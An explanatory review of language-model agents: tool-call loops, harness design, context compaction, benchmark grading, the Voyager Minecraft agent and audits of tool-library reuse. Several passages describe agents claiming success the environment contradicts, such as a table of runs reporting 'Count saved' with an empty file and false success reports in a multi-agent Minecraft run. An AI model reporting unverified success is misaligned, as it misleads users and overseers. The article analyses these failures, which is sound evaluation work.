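# Language-model agents that use tools, explore environments and check their own work: the evidence and its reliability

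## What is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, then returns the results as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. Its environment may be a folder of source code, a website, a customer database, a video game or a robot's surroundings. Programmers use agents to find and fix bugs. Other agents search the web, handle customers' requests or operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is close to how most current research uses the word.

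Some people use the term "agent" more loosely. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. A program that always drafts an advertisement and then translates it is a workflow, no matter how good its model is. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step and when the work ends.

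### From text to action

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot, for example, open a file. It receives its input, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each prompt has to include any information about earlier events that the model needs.

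The model acts on the world through tool calls. The prompt lists the available tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool named `shell` whose arguments include a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Instead of answering, the model can write a short piece of structured text that names `shell` and gives the command `cat README.md`. The harness, which is the software around the model, recognises this text, runs the command on a real machine, and appends the request and its output to the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the turn.

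Stripped of detail, the loop looks like this:

```
context = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]
trajectory = copy of context

repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context and trajectory
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                      # the final message
    result = execute(output.tool_call)     # may be an error message
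    append result to context and trajectory
    if context is nearly full:
        context = summarise(context)

return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

Here `context` is the text the model receives at each call, and `trajectory` is the full record of the run. The two are identical until the harness shortens the context.

### One small task

Suppose a user asks an agent to count the lines of `server.log` that contain the word "timeout" and save the number in `count.txt`. (The example is invented, but the commands behave as described.) The first prompt contains the harness's standing instructions, a description of the shell tool, the name of the current folder and the user's request.

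The model's first output is the shell command `grep -c timeout server.log > count.txt`. The part before `>` counts the lines that contain "timeout", and `>` writes the count to `count.txt`. The harness runs the command and gets the error "No such file or directory" because the log is in another folder. It appends the error message to the context like any other result and keeps running. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) builds a small research agent that handles errors in a similar way. When the agent requests a missing document, it gets an error that lists the available documents, which the model can use to correct its next call.

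On the second call, the prompt contains the failed command and its error message. The model outputs a search command, `find . -name server.log`, which returns `./logs/server.log`. Its third output is the corrected command, `grep -c timeout logs/server.log > count.txt`. This prints nothing because the count goes into the file. The fourth output, `cat count.txt`, displays the count, 17. The loop ends with the fifth output, which has no tool call and only tells the user that 17 lines match and that `count.txt` holds the number.

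Adding an error message and a search result to the context was enough for the model to repair the failed command, without any change to its weights.

### From ReAct to reinforcement learning

Earlier systems let language models issue search queries or commands to robots. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning between the actions. At each step, a ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions the environment accepts and *L* is the set of all possible passages of language. A choice from *L*, called a thought, does not change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where it influences what the model writes next.

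The main method involved no training. Yao and colleagues put one to six worked examples in the prompt of an existing model, Google's PaLM-540B, and had it continue in the same format on a new question. For questions about facts, they allowed three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. One of their handwritten examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into. A search for the orogeny returns an introduction that doesn't mention an eastern sector. The next thought is therefore to look up "eastern sector" on the page, which shows that it extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name refers to two distinct regions, so the next thought is to search for "High Plains (United States)", and that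 page gives a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the interleaved thoughts explain the method's gains, but the alternation of text, action and observation became a standard layout.

Models learn long tasks poorly by imitating a few examples. Developers now train them to act by reinforcement learning, scoring the agent's behaviour and adjusting the model accordingly. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes this training as multi-step interaction with executable environments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Cursor, describes one such procedure for a coding model. The training system picks a programming problem, places the code in an isolated container and runs the agent on the problem several times. Each run, or rollout, is a series of tool calls and responses that leaves the code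 in some final state. The system rewards that result for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, then changes the model's weights to make the better rollouts more probable.

A rollout's score is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If four rollouts on one problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful rollout scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful rollout and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others.

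The reward usually arrives only after the run is over, which is the problem *TRACE* (2026) studies. A run of two hundred tool calls may produce a single number, so a wasted command in a successful run gets the same credit as the command that solved the problem. Training can also instil unwanted habits. Cursor's researchers noticed their model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal instead of its other tools. They occasionally added extra rewards to correct such behaviour.

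### What the harness contributes

The model can respond only to the input the harness gives it. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the harness builds the context, passes tool calls to the environment, validates outputs, and determines when to retry, ask for help or stop.

Small choices in the design of a harness matter a good deal. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after the agent left the project's main folder. They changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. In the log-counting task, a harness that passed along a command's normal output but dropped its error messages would have returned the same empty result for the failed `grep` as for the successful one.

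A model can learn some of what its harness supplies. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers revised the harness while the model was learning. After training, the agent kept the benefit of written guidance even when that guidance was removed, but it still needed the tools and the hooks (small programs that run automatically at set points in the loop) to perform fully.

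The harness also controls when a run ends. A run normally ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, but the model may never send one. Yao and colleagues saw their agent get stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Harnesses usually guard against this with a step limit. In He's research agent, the limit is 12 model calls unless the user sets another number.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Every command and every result adds to the prompt, so a long job can overflow the window. He's agent reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, roughly 329,000 in all, before writing its conclusions. Windows have grown, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents a model designed for a million tokens. Larger windows don't fully solve the problem, because models recall details less accurately as the context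 fills up, an effect He calls context rot.

Harnesses therefore summarise, or "compact", old context. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) specifies a procedure that the Chinese developer Z.ai used in training its GLM-5.2 model. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain free, the harness asks the model for a summary covering the original goal, the actions completed, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and likely next steps. The new context consists of the standing instructions, that summary and, normally, the last two steps word for word. The model no longer sees anything else, though the trajectory still contains it. When Li and colleagues kept the same model doing the work and changed only the model writing the summaries, the share of software faults repaired ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Their training method gives the summary the same reward as the rest of the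 run, so omitting a crucial file path from the summary tends to lower the reward for writing it.

A gentler measure is for the harness to delete the text of old tool results but keep a note that the call took place, which is safe enough if the agent can fetch the material again. Another is to provide a memory, a set of files outside the context where the agent writes notes for later sessions. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, used such a memory to store working programs. Engineers at Anthropic have also used a complete reset, in which a new context starts from a handoff file written during the previous one.

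### State, belief and report

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the execution of a tool call as

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

where *d* is the tool, *u* its arguments and *s* the state of the environment beforehand. The call produces feedback *f* and a new state *s′*. The agent receives *f*, plus whatever further observation the harness supplies. It never receives *s′* whole.

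The failed command in the log-counting task shows the gap, because it changed the environment in a way the agent had no evidence of. The agent received only an error message about `server.log`. But a command line creates the file named after the `>` sign before it runs the command, so the folder now also contained an empty `count.txt`.

An agent's belief about the environment is whatever its context and outputs imply about the environment's state. "Belief" is shorthand here and doesn't imply inner experience. In a survey of agent research, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) complain that standard descriptions often conflate the agent's context with the state of the environment, which they model as something the agent can't observe directly. A belief can be wrong because the agent never observed the relevant part of the environment, or because the environment has changed since it did. It can also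 be wrong when the correct information is in the agent's context. In a household text game that Yao and colleagues used, an agent running without thoughts kept attempting impossible actions with a pepper shaker in a sink, even though its context showed that the sink held no pepper shaker.

The report is the message the user reads at the end. In the pseudocode it is the line `return output`, and nothing in the loop compares that output with the environment. As Bolin points out, the main product of a coding agent is often the changed files on the machine, yet the turn still closes with a message. Three possible endings of the log-counting task put the same message in front of the user:

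| How the run ends | True state of `count.txt` | Agent's belief | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repairs the command and reads the file | Contains 17 | Contains 17 | "Count saved" |
| Harness drops the error message and the agent stops | Empty | Contains the count | "Count saved" |
| Agent receives the error and stops anyway | Empty | The command failed | "Count saved" |

If the harness drops an error message, the agent may report success because it wrongly believes it succeeded. An agent can also report success with the error still in its context, in which case its own trajectory contradicts the report. *AutoCompact* (2026), a study of summaries in coding agents, describes a milder version of this second case. One summary correctly recorded an unresolved syntax error in the code but then proposed finishing without further action. The run failed its evaluation on a syntax error.

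### Benchmarks, evaluators and success rates

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, each with a starting environment and a rule for what counts as success. The evaluator, or grader, applies the rule. For the log-counting task, it could be a short script that sets up a fresh folder, runs the agent, opens `count.txt` and compares the contents with 17. What the test measures depends on the details of the rule. An evaluator that checked only whether `count.txt` exists, or only the closing message, would pass all three endings in the table.

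Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a booking agent. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real faults in Python software, runs the project's tests after the agent has finished. The agent passes if the tests that exposed the fault now succeed and it has broken none of the others. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, checks the site's records to see whether an order went through, since a confirmation page could appear without an order being placed. When a script can't judge the result, as with the quality of a research summary, the grader may be a person or a second language model working from written criteria. A model can grade the same work differently each time, so its judgments need checking against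 people's.

The success rate is the number of attempts that pass divided by the number of attempts. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful evaluators run each task several times. Eight passes in ten runs of the log-counting task would be a rate of 80%. An average over a whole benchmark is harder to interpret, because 50% could mean that the agent always solves half the tasks or that it solves every task half the time. The rate also measures one model in one harness, with a given set of tools and a given step limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks do not support a comparison between two models unless the people publishing the scores disclose the harness.

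## What did the Voyager experiment in Minecraft show?

Almost everything new about Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, was in its harness, the software around the language model. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used only prompts to direct an unmodified GPT-4, OpenAI's model, and built a harness that set goals, saved working programs and checked results.

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world of blocks and gathers materials to make tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Players call this progression the technology tree. The game doesn't require players to follow it, so an agent given no goals has to choose its own. Researchers can measure the agent's progress by how far along the tree it gets.

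### From a proposed task to a stored skill

Voyager uses GPT-4 to propose each new task, in a component called the automatic curriculum. The prompt includes the overall aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible", what the agent is carrying, the blocks and creatures nearby, its health and position, and the tasks it has completed or failed. Voyager also uses GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, to generate questions and answers about the game as background. The harness adds this information gradually. For example, it leaves out nearby creatures until the agent has completed five tasks.

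The prompt also rules out tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, because Voyager has no vision and can't reliably confirm that it has placed four torches or dug a hole of the right shape. The curriculum therefore keeps mostly to goals that change the player's inventory or health.

Suppose the curriculum's next task is to craft a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function, and the harness runs it in the game. In Wang and colleagues' example, the game's feedback is that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 receives this feedback with its old code and writes a new version. The new code first counts the sticks and planks, mines an acacia log if there are too few, and then crafts planks, sticks and finally the shovel.

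If the program had crashed, GPT-4 would also have received the error message. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe", the interpreter returned an error because no such item existed, and the next version of the program made a wooden axe.

A separate GPT-4 call then acts as critic. It receives the task and the agent's current state, and returns a verdict, a reason and, after a failure, advice. If the verdict is success, the harness saves the function. Otherwise, it adds the advice to the prompt for the next attempt. After four failed rounds, the harness marks the task as failed and gets a new one from the curriculum, though the same task can come up again later.

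When Voyager saves a function, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and an embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness embeds that suggestion together with the latest feedback and copies the five programs with the closest vectors into GPT-4's prompt. New functions can call stored ones, so GPT-4 can write a program for making an iron tool without working out again how to make sticks. In 309 test retrievals, the right skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

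The critic is partly a grounded check, meaning one that uses evidence from the environment and not only the model's opinion. However, a model interprets the evidence from the game, and the prompt includes only the final state. In one of the prompt's examples, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. By that reasoning, an agent that had picked up the flesh during an earlier task would also pass.

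### What Voyager achieved

No existing language-model agent could play Minecraft without modification, so the researchers adapted three methods designed for text: ReAct, Reflexion, which adds written reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT, which splits a large goal into subgoals. They told each agent to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Reflexion also had Voyager's critic. AutoGPT had no critic and treated a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error. None had Voyager's curriculum or skill library.

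Each system had three runs of up to 160 prompting iterations, which are roughly rounds of writing and running code. According to the published lists, Voyager's runs found 63, 58 and 67 different items and AutoGPT's found 11, 22 and 25, which gives the headline figure of 3.3 times as many. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the baselines. Its worst run found more than twice as many items as any rival's best run, so the ranking looks secure even with so few runs.

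The claim that Voyager reached milestones "up to 15.3 times faster" requires more careful interpretation. The table gives the average number of iterations taken to reach each tool level, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| System | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
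| AutoGPT | 92 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| ReAct and Reflexion | none | none | none | none |

The factor of 15.3 is for the wooden tool, the easiest step. It falls to 8.5 for stone and 6.4 for iron. Voyager was the only system to make a diamond tool, but it did so in only one of three runs, which is weak evidence that it could do so reliably.

AutoGPT's row is also hard to reconcile with the item lists. One of its three lists contains eleven items and no tools, yet the milestone figures show AutoGPT making an iron tool in every run. Separate or longer runs would explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the speed ratios deserve less weight than the item counts.

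The baselines were also weak. Two of them failed to make even a wooden tool in 160 iterations, which shows how badly a bare text agent coped with a vague instruction to explore. Beating such weak baselines by a large margin is little evidence of how good Voyager was in absolute terms.

To test transfer, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals. Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts, taking an average of 18 to 21 iterations depending on the task. Without the library it still succeeded in eleven of the twelve, but the averages rose to between 26 and 36. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own and succeeded in four of twelve when given Voyager's library.

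The stored programs worked in a world the agent had never visited, and also when a different agent used them. For Voyager itself, they mostly saved time on tasks it could already do. All four tasks require smelted iron, which all of Voyager's exploration runs had produced, so the tasks were well suited to reusing stored programs. The iteration counts also leave out the work of building the library, which matters in any comparison at equal computation.

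### Taking the parts away

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. The Voyager ablations measured this by the number of different items the agent discovered.

Discoveries fell most, by 93%, when the harness picked the next target at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, instead of following GPT-4's curriculum. A random target is often out of reach, such as a diamond sword for a player with no pickaxe. The result shows that the order of targets matters a great deal and that GPT-4 could supply a workable one, but not whether GPT-4's order is better than other sensible ones. The researchers also tried a handwritten curriculum, which found fewer items than GPT-4's, but it was a list of ten steps ending in a single diamond, so a player following it would have little reason to collect much else.

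Removing the critic cut discoveries by 73%, more than removing either the environment feedback or the execution errors. Part of that loss occurred because the harness had no signal to stop without the critic's verdict. It ran four rounds on every task, including those the first program had already solved, so 160 iterations covered at most 40 tasks. The ablation can't separate the benefit of the critic's advice after a failure from the benefit of its signal to move on after a success. It also doesn't measure how often the verdicts were right, since even a critic that makes some mistakes can help an agent that would otherwise waste most of its attempts.

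Without the skill library, Voyager kept pace with the full version early on and then tended to level off, which fits the idea that saved programs matter more as tasks grow longer. The iron-tool and diamond-tool figures also support this idea, but only weakly, because they come from three runs each.

Voyager's performance depended as much on the model writing the code as on the harness. It found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, even though GPT-4 handled the curriculum and the criticism in both versions. Switching to GPT-3.5 therefore cut the number of items by about 82%, a larger loss than from removing the critic. A later version of GPT-4 performed about the same as the original.

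### How much of it was discovery?

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager as making new discoveries without human intervention. Much of what it found was new to that run, but GPT-4's training had already covered Minecraft thoroughly. As *Lomekwi* (2026) points out, a model trained on the fact that zombies drop rotten flesh doesn't have to work that out when it meets a zombie. Wang and colleagues openly describe Voyager's curriculum as drawing on the "internet-scale knowledge" in GPT-4.

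Yu and Lu (2024) tested this dependence in *ADAM* by changing Minecraft's crafting recipes so that published guides no longer matched them, then rerunning Voyager with GPT-4-turbo. Each condition had three runs of up to 200 steps.

| Milestone | Normal recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 8 steps (3/3) | 95 steps (2/3) |
| Stone tool | 10 steps (3/3) | 152 steps (2/3) |
| Iron tool | 27 steps (3/3) | none (0/3) |
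| Diamond | 113 steps (2/3) | none (0/3) |

A task that had taken eight steps now took about twelve times as many. Yu and Lu's own agent still reached diamonds in two of three runs with the altered recipes. It learned the new recipes by withholding one ingredient at a time and repeating the action. It could do this because its harness could restart the game with a chosen inventory.

Yu and Lu disclose a serious confound. They kept Voyager's original feedback messages, which name missing ingredients and may not have matched the new recipes. Voyager's performance may therefore have suffered from wrong feedback as well as from its model's outdated knowledge. I read the collapse as evidence that Voyager's speed depended on having correct recipes from some source, not as proof that GPT-4-turbo couldn't learn new ones.

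The interface also automated much of the gameplay. Voyager controlled its character through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for Minecraft bots, to which the researchers added ready-made functions. One call to `killMob` attacks a creature and collects what it drops, and `mineBlock` finds and gathers blocks up to 32 blocks away. The agent received the names of nearby blocks as text and never had to recognise anything on a screen. When it died, it came back to life with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play from screen images by keyboard and mouse because they considered the comparison unfair.

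Voyager found a river in two of three attempts when it had text describing its surroundings, and in none of three after Yu and Lu removed that text. This is unsurprising, since the agent had no other way to perceive a river, but it shows how much Voyager relied on the text.

Comparing agents by prompting iterations also favours Voyager, because an iteration isn't a fixed amount of computation. One round of Voyager can include a call to write code, a call to the critic and further calls for background and retrieval, while a round of ReAct needs much less. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time. A comparison by tokens or dollars might still have favoured Voyager, given the size of its lead in items, but the margin could have been quite different.

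The researchers acknowledge errors in every part of the system. The curriculum sometimes called for a copper sword or chestplate, which didn't exist in the game. The code writer tried to burn cobblestone as fuel and called functions that the harness didn't provide. The critic sometimes failed to accept spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. A task that requires a nonexistent item wastes up to four rounds before the harness abandons the task, and a wrongly rejected success can make the agent repeat finished work. The paper gives no error rate for the critic.

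### Later Minecraft agents

When Wang and colleagues built Voyager, GPT-4's programming interface accepted only text. They showed that people could compensate by watching the screen and giving the agent advice, and with this help it built a house. *VoyagerVision* (2025) adds visual input to the design.

A model's prior knowledge of Minecraft is harder to remove. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,382 small Minecraft tasks and discarded those that depended heavily on the game's peculiar rules, leaving 1,497. It combined these into longer tasks with hidden prerequisites, such as making the right tool before mining a block. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 77.7% of the single-step tasks but only 23.9% of those with hidden prerequisites. The same model had helped filter the tasks and build the benchmark, which could favour it, although people screened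 the results and the scoring used fixed rules. Newer models have since appeared, so the gap between short and long tasks is more informative than the scores.

By October 2026, a team of agents could finish the game without Voyager's specialised components. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four of Google's general-purpose coding agents whose one objective was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had Mineflayer and its route-finding plugin, but no curriculum, starting library or ready-made game functions. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The model calls cost about $520 at introductory list prices.

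Voyager's main ideas remained, but mostly as general instructions and as habits of the agents. The prompt told the agents to verify the result of each action, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory, without specifying which tools or lessons. The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs. Early on, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and a helper containing the fix appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. The agents also caught some claims of success that the state of the game contradicted. One retracted an announcement two minutes later, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". Another noticed that a teammate had burned to death one second before it reported returning with blaze powder, a crafting ingredient.

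The agents knew the game but still found the ending hard. The dragon killed them 69 times. About 21 hours in, an agent finally pointed out that crystals on nearby pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The team then worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt, and destroyed all ten.

The setting was still favourable, because the game ran on Easy difficulty and Mineflayer reported blocks hidden behind solid rock and even the dragon's internal state. Faldor and colleagues say the run tests whether an agent can turn existing knowledge into working programs, not whether it can master an unfamiliar game. They describe a single run, with no comparison that removes the shared notes or the instruction to verify, so it doesn't show how often the team would win or whether it needed the notes or the instruction.

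## Do agents make tools that they reuse?

The published savings from Voyager's library exclude the work of building it, and there is a similar doubt about later agents that make their own tools. An agent's score can rise because it uses its library, or only because building the library gave the model more attempts at the problem.

Suppose an agent regularly has to count error messages in server logs. To make a tool for this and reuse it, the agent must recognize that the job recurs often enough to justify a general script rather than a one-line command, and write a script that works. It must then store the script under a description that brings it up next time, and call it instead of writing a new one. An agent can be good at some of these steps and bad at others. If it writes and stores good scripts but never reuses them, it may still have a high success rate, because it solves every task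 from scratch.

### A strong model makes the tool, a cheap one uses it

Early work concentrated on writing the tools. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed LATM, in which GPT-4 writes a Python function once for each type of task and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it from then on.

GPT-4 writes a function from three solved examples. If the function crashes, the error message is added to the prompt and GPT-4 tries again, up to three times. It then uses three more examples to write tests, which turn questions in English into calls to the function. If a test fails, GPT-4 can correct the call but not the function. Finally, it packages the function and the sample calls as a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answers each new question by writing one call for the software to run.

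One task is a puzzle about the order of five objects. GPT-4 wrote a function that tries all 120 possible orders and keeps the one that fits the conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to translate the puzzle's sentences into conditions.

| Task (240 questions each) | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
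| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Closing brackets correctly | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% |

The gains are large, but part of them comes from running code, because the models without a tool had to work everything out in words. Reuse was also guaranteed, because Cai and colleagues sorted the questions by type beforehand and supplied 240 of each. In a separate test on mixed questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the right existing tool 94% of the time and was 95% accurate at detecting whether a question needed a new one. Making the tools took a stronger model. On three of the six tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five attempts to write a working tool, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

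*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) used a single model, ChatGPT, in four stages. ChatGPT wrote a general tool for a type of problem, then wrote code that applied the tool to the specific problem. The software ran both, and if there was an error, ChatGPT corrected them. Writing the tool separately was meant to keep the abstract reasoning apart from the details of the problem. ChatGPT reached 59.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 94.7% on TabMWP, which asks for simple calculations from tables. Because the method makes a tool for each problem, these scores are evidence about writing tools but provide little evidence about reusing them.

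*CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built a library of functions in advance. GPT-4 solved a sample of training problems in code and rewrote each solution as a general function, with parameters in place of the specific names and numbers. The system kept a function only if it still solved the original problem, and removed duplicates. For each new question, the system looked for functions whose original problem, name and description resembled what the question needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote an answer with the best matches in its prompt. On questions about images, CRAFT improved on the best earlier method by about 43% in relative terms.

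### When a tool pays for itself

If making a tool costs *M*, and a job costs *a* without the tool and *b* with it, the tool breaks even after

*n* = *M* / (*a* − *b*)

uses. Take a GPT-3.5 Turbo call as the unit, with a GPT-4 call at 15 units, and assume that all calls to a model are the same length, which is a simplification. A tool that GPT-4 makes in three calls then costs 45 units. Each later question costs 1 unit instead of 15, a saving of 14, and 45/14 is about 3.2, so the tool has paid for itself by the fourth question.

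Retries quickly raise the number of questions needed to break even. A tool that takes nine calls to make costs 135 units and breaks even at the tenth question. GPT-4 produced a valid tool for the ordering puzzle in three of five attempts, so the expected cost of getting one, including failed attempts, is at least 45/0.6 = 75 units, which takes six questions to recover.

The answer also depends heavily on what the tool is compared with. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo working alone, the tool saves no money because its description makes every prompt longer, so only better accuracy could justify using it. A library that makes each job more expensive without improving accuracy never breaks even, however often the agent uses it, and at least one published system seems to have this problem.

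### Little reuse, and little gain for the money

*Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) audited three systems whose developers had reported gains from a library. LEGO-Prover translates English proofs into a formal language so that the proof checker Isabelle can verify them. One group of processes attempts the proofs while another proves and revises lemmas, small results that later proofs could use. TroVE writes 15 programs for each maths or table question and takes the most common answer. Five of the programs are written without the library, five import functions from it and five write new functions. AgentOptimizer writes and revises a set of Python functions on training problems, then offers them to the model as tools on the test problems.

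The auditors looked for reuse only in correct solutions, because reuse in wrong ones can't explain a better score. For LEGO-Prover, they checked whether a lemma from the library appeared in a finished proof, either word for word or by name, and whether it appeared in more than one. They ran the system with o3-mini, Qwen3-14B, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. In total across the five models, the prompts of successful attempts contained 1,583 lemmas. Of these, 346 appeared by name in at least one proof, and at most five appeared in a second.

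A proof might also borrow from a lemma without copying it. To catch this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured the longest sequence of symbols that a lemma and a proof share in the same order, as a fraction of the lemma's length. Many proofs borrowed heavily from a lemma, but two proofs hardly ever borrowed from the same one. For example, one lemma states that the product of the terms 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k), for *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, is 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n), which is exactly what one problem needs and is useless nearly everywhere else. This measure could miss very free paraphrase, so they also compared embeddings of the lemmas and proofs, and again found that lemmas were close to one proof and much further from the next closest.

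The other two systems did reuse their functions. TroVE's functions were mostly trivial, such as one that adds up a column, and some were wrong. One that was supposed to test for cubes checked whether *x*³ equals *x*. AgentOptimizer's functions were more substantial, such as one that computes the volume and surface area of a cone.

The audit also compared costs. When both methods had the same number of attempts, as in the original evaluation, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o proved 29.3% of a sample of competition problems, against 23.1% for Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library. But LEGO-Prover cost $125.40 and Draft-Sketch-Prove cost $22.90. The first four rows below show the results after LEGO-Prover's attempts were cut until the costs matched.

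| System | Model | Test | With library | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover | GPT-4o | Formal proofs, 20% sample | 23.8% for $22.60 | 23.1% for $22.90 |
| LEGO-Prover | o3-mini | Formal proofs, 10% sample | 15.3% for $17.40 | 19.4% for $16.50 |
| LEGO-Prover | GPT-4o mini | Formal proofs, all | 17.5% for $11.90 | 35.9% for $12.10 |
| LEGO-Prover | Llama 3.1 8B | Formal proofs, all | 15.7% for 38.9m tokens | 8.2% for 40.5m tokens |
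| AgentOptimizer | GPT-4o | Geometry | 64.2% for $11.22 | 66.3% for $1.28 |

AgentOptimizer's row does not compare the methods at equal cost. The simpler method, a ReAct agent with a Python interpreter, performed about as well for a ninth of the money, so there was no performance gap to adjust for cost. Most of AgentOptimizer's cost was for training, which many later users could share. Even without that cost, the library usually made answering a question 17% to 40% more expensive. AgentOptimizer also had the most sensible functions and genuine reuse, so reuse alone does not guarantee that a library helps.

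The library system still did better in a few cases, most clearly LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1. When the auditors stopped lemmas from passing between problems and changed nothing else, the system solved 30.9%, against 29.0% with sharing, so reuse didn't cause the improvement. They suspect that the model is better at revising code than at writing it in one go. TroVE with CodeLlama 7B beat a baseline that used about as much compute on several kinds of maths problem, for example scoring 20.4% against 15.4% on precalculus. The auditors' runs produced only one library function for precalculus, so the library is unlikely to explain that gain either. On table questions, the same model scored 45.4% without TroVE and 40.1% with it.

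The audit shows that a system can appear to learn from its library when it is just using more computation per problem. But the models tested are all small or older, and the o3-mini and Qwen results come from a tenth of the test set, so the audit doesn't rule out that a 2026 frontier model could build a useful library.

### Skills written as instructions

Many agents now store what they learn as skills in a narrower sense: folders that each contain a file of written instructions and sometimes a few scripts. The harness shows the model a one-line description of each skill, and the model opens the full text when the skill seems relevant.

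*SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with and without instructions of this kind in seven combinations of model and harness, using models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. Skills that people had written and checked raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, ranging from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. When the models wrote their own skills before starting a task, there was no benefit on average. This may be because a model that hasn't tried anything yet can only write down what it already knows.

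An agent that writes skills after doing a task has more information to use. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) orders 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, so that work on earlier tasks can help with later ones. After each task, the agent gets the evaluator's feedback and may add or revise skills. GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly always did better this way than when they started each task from scratch.

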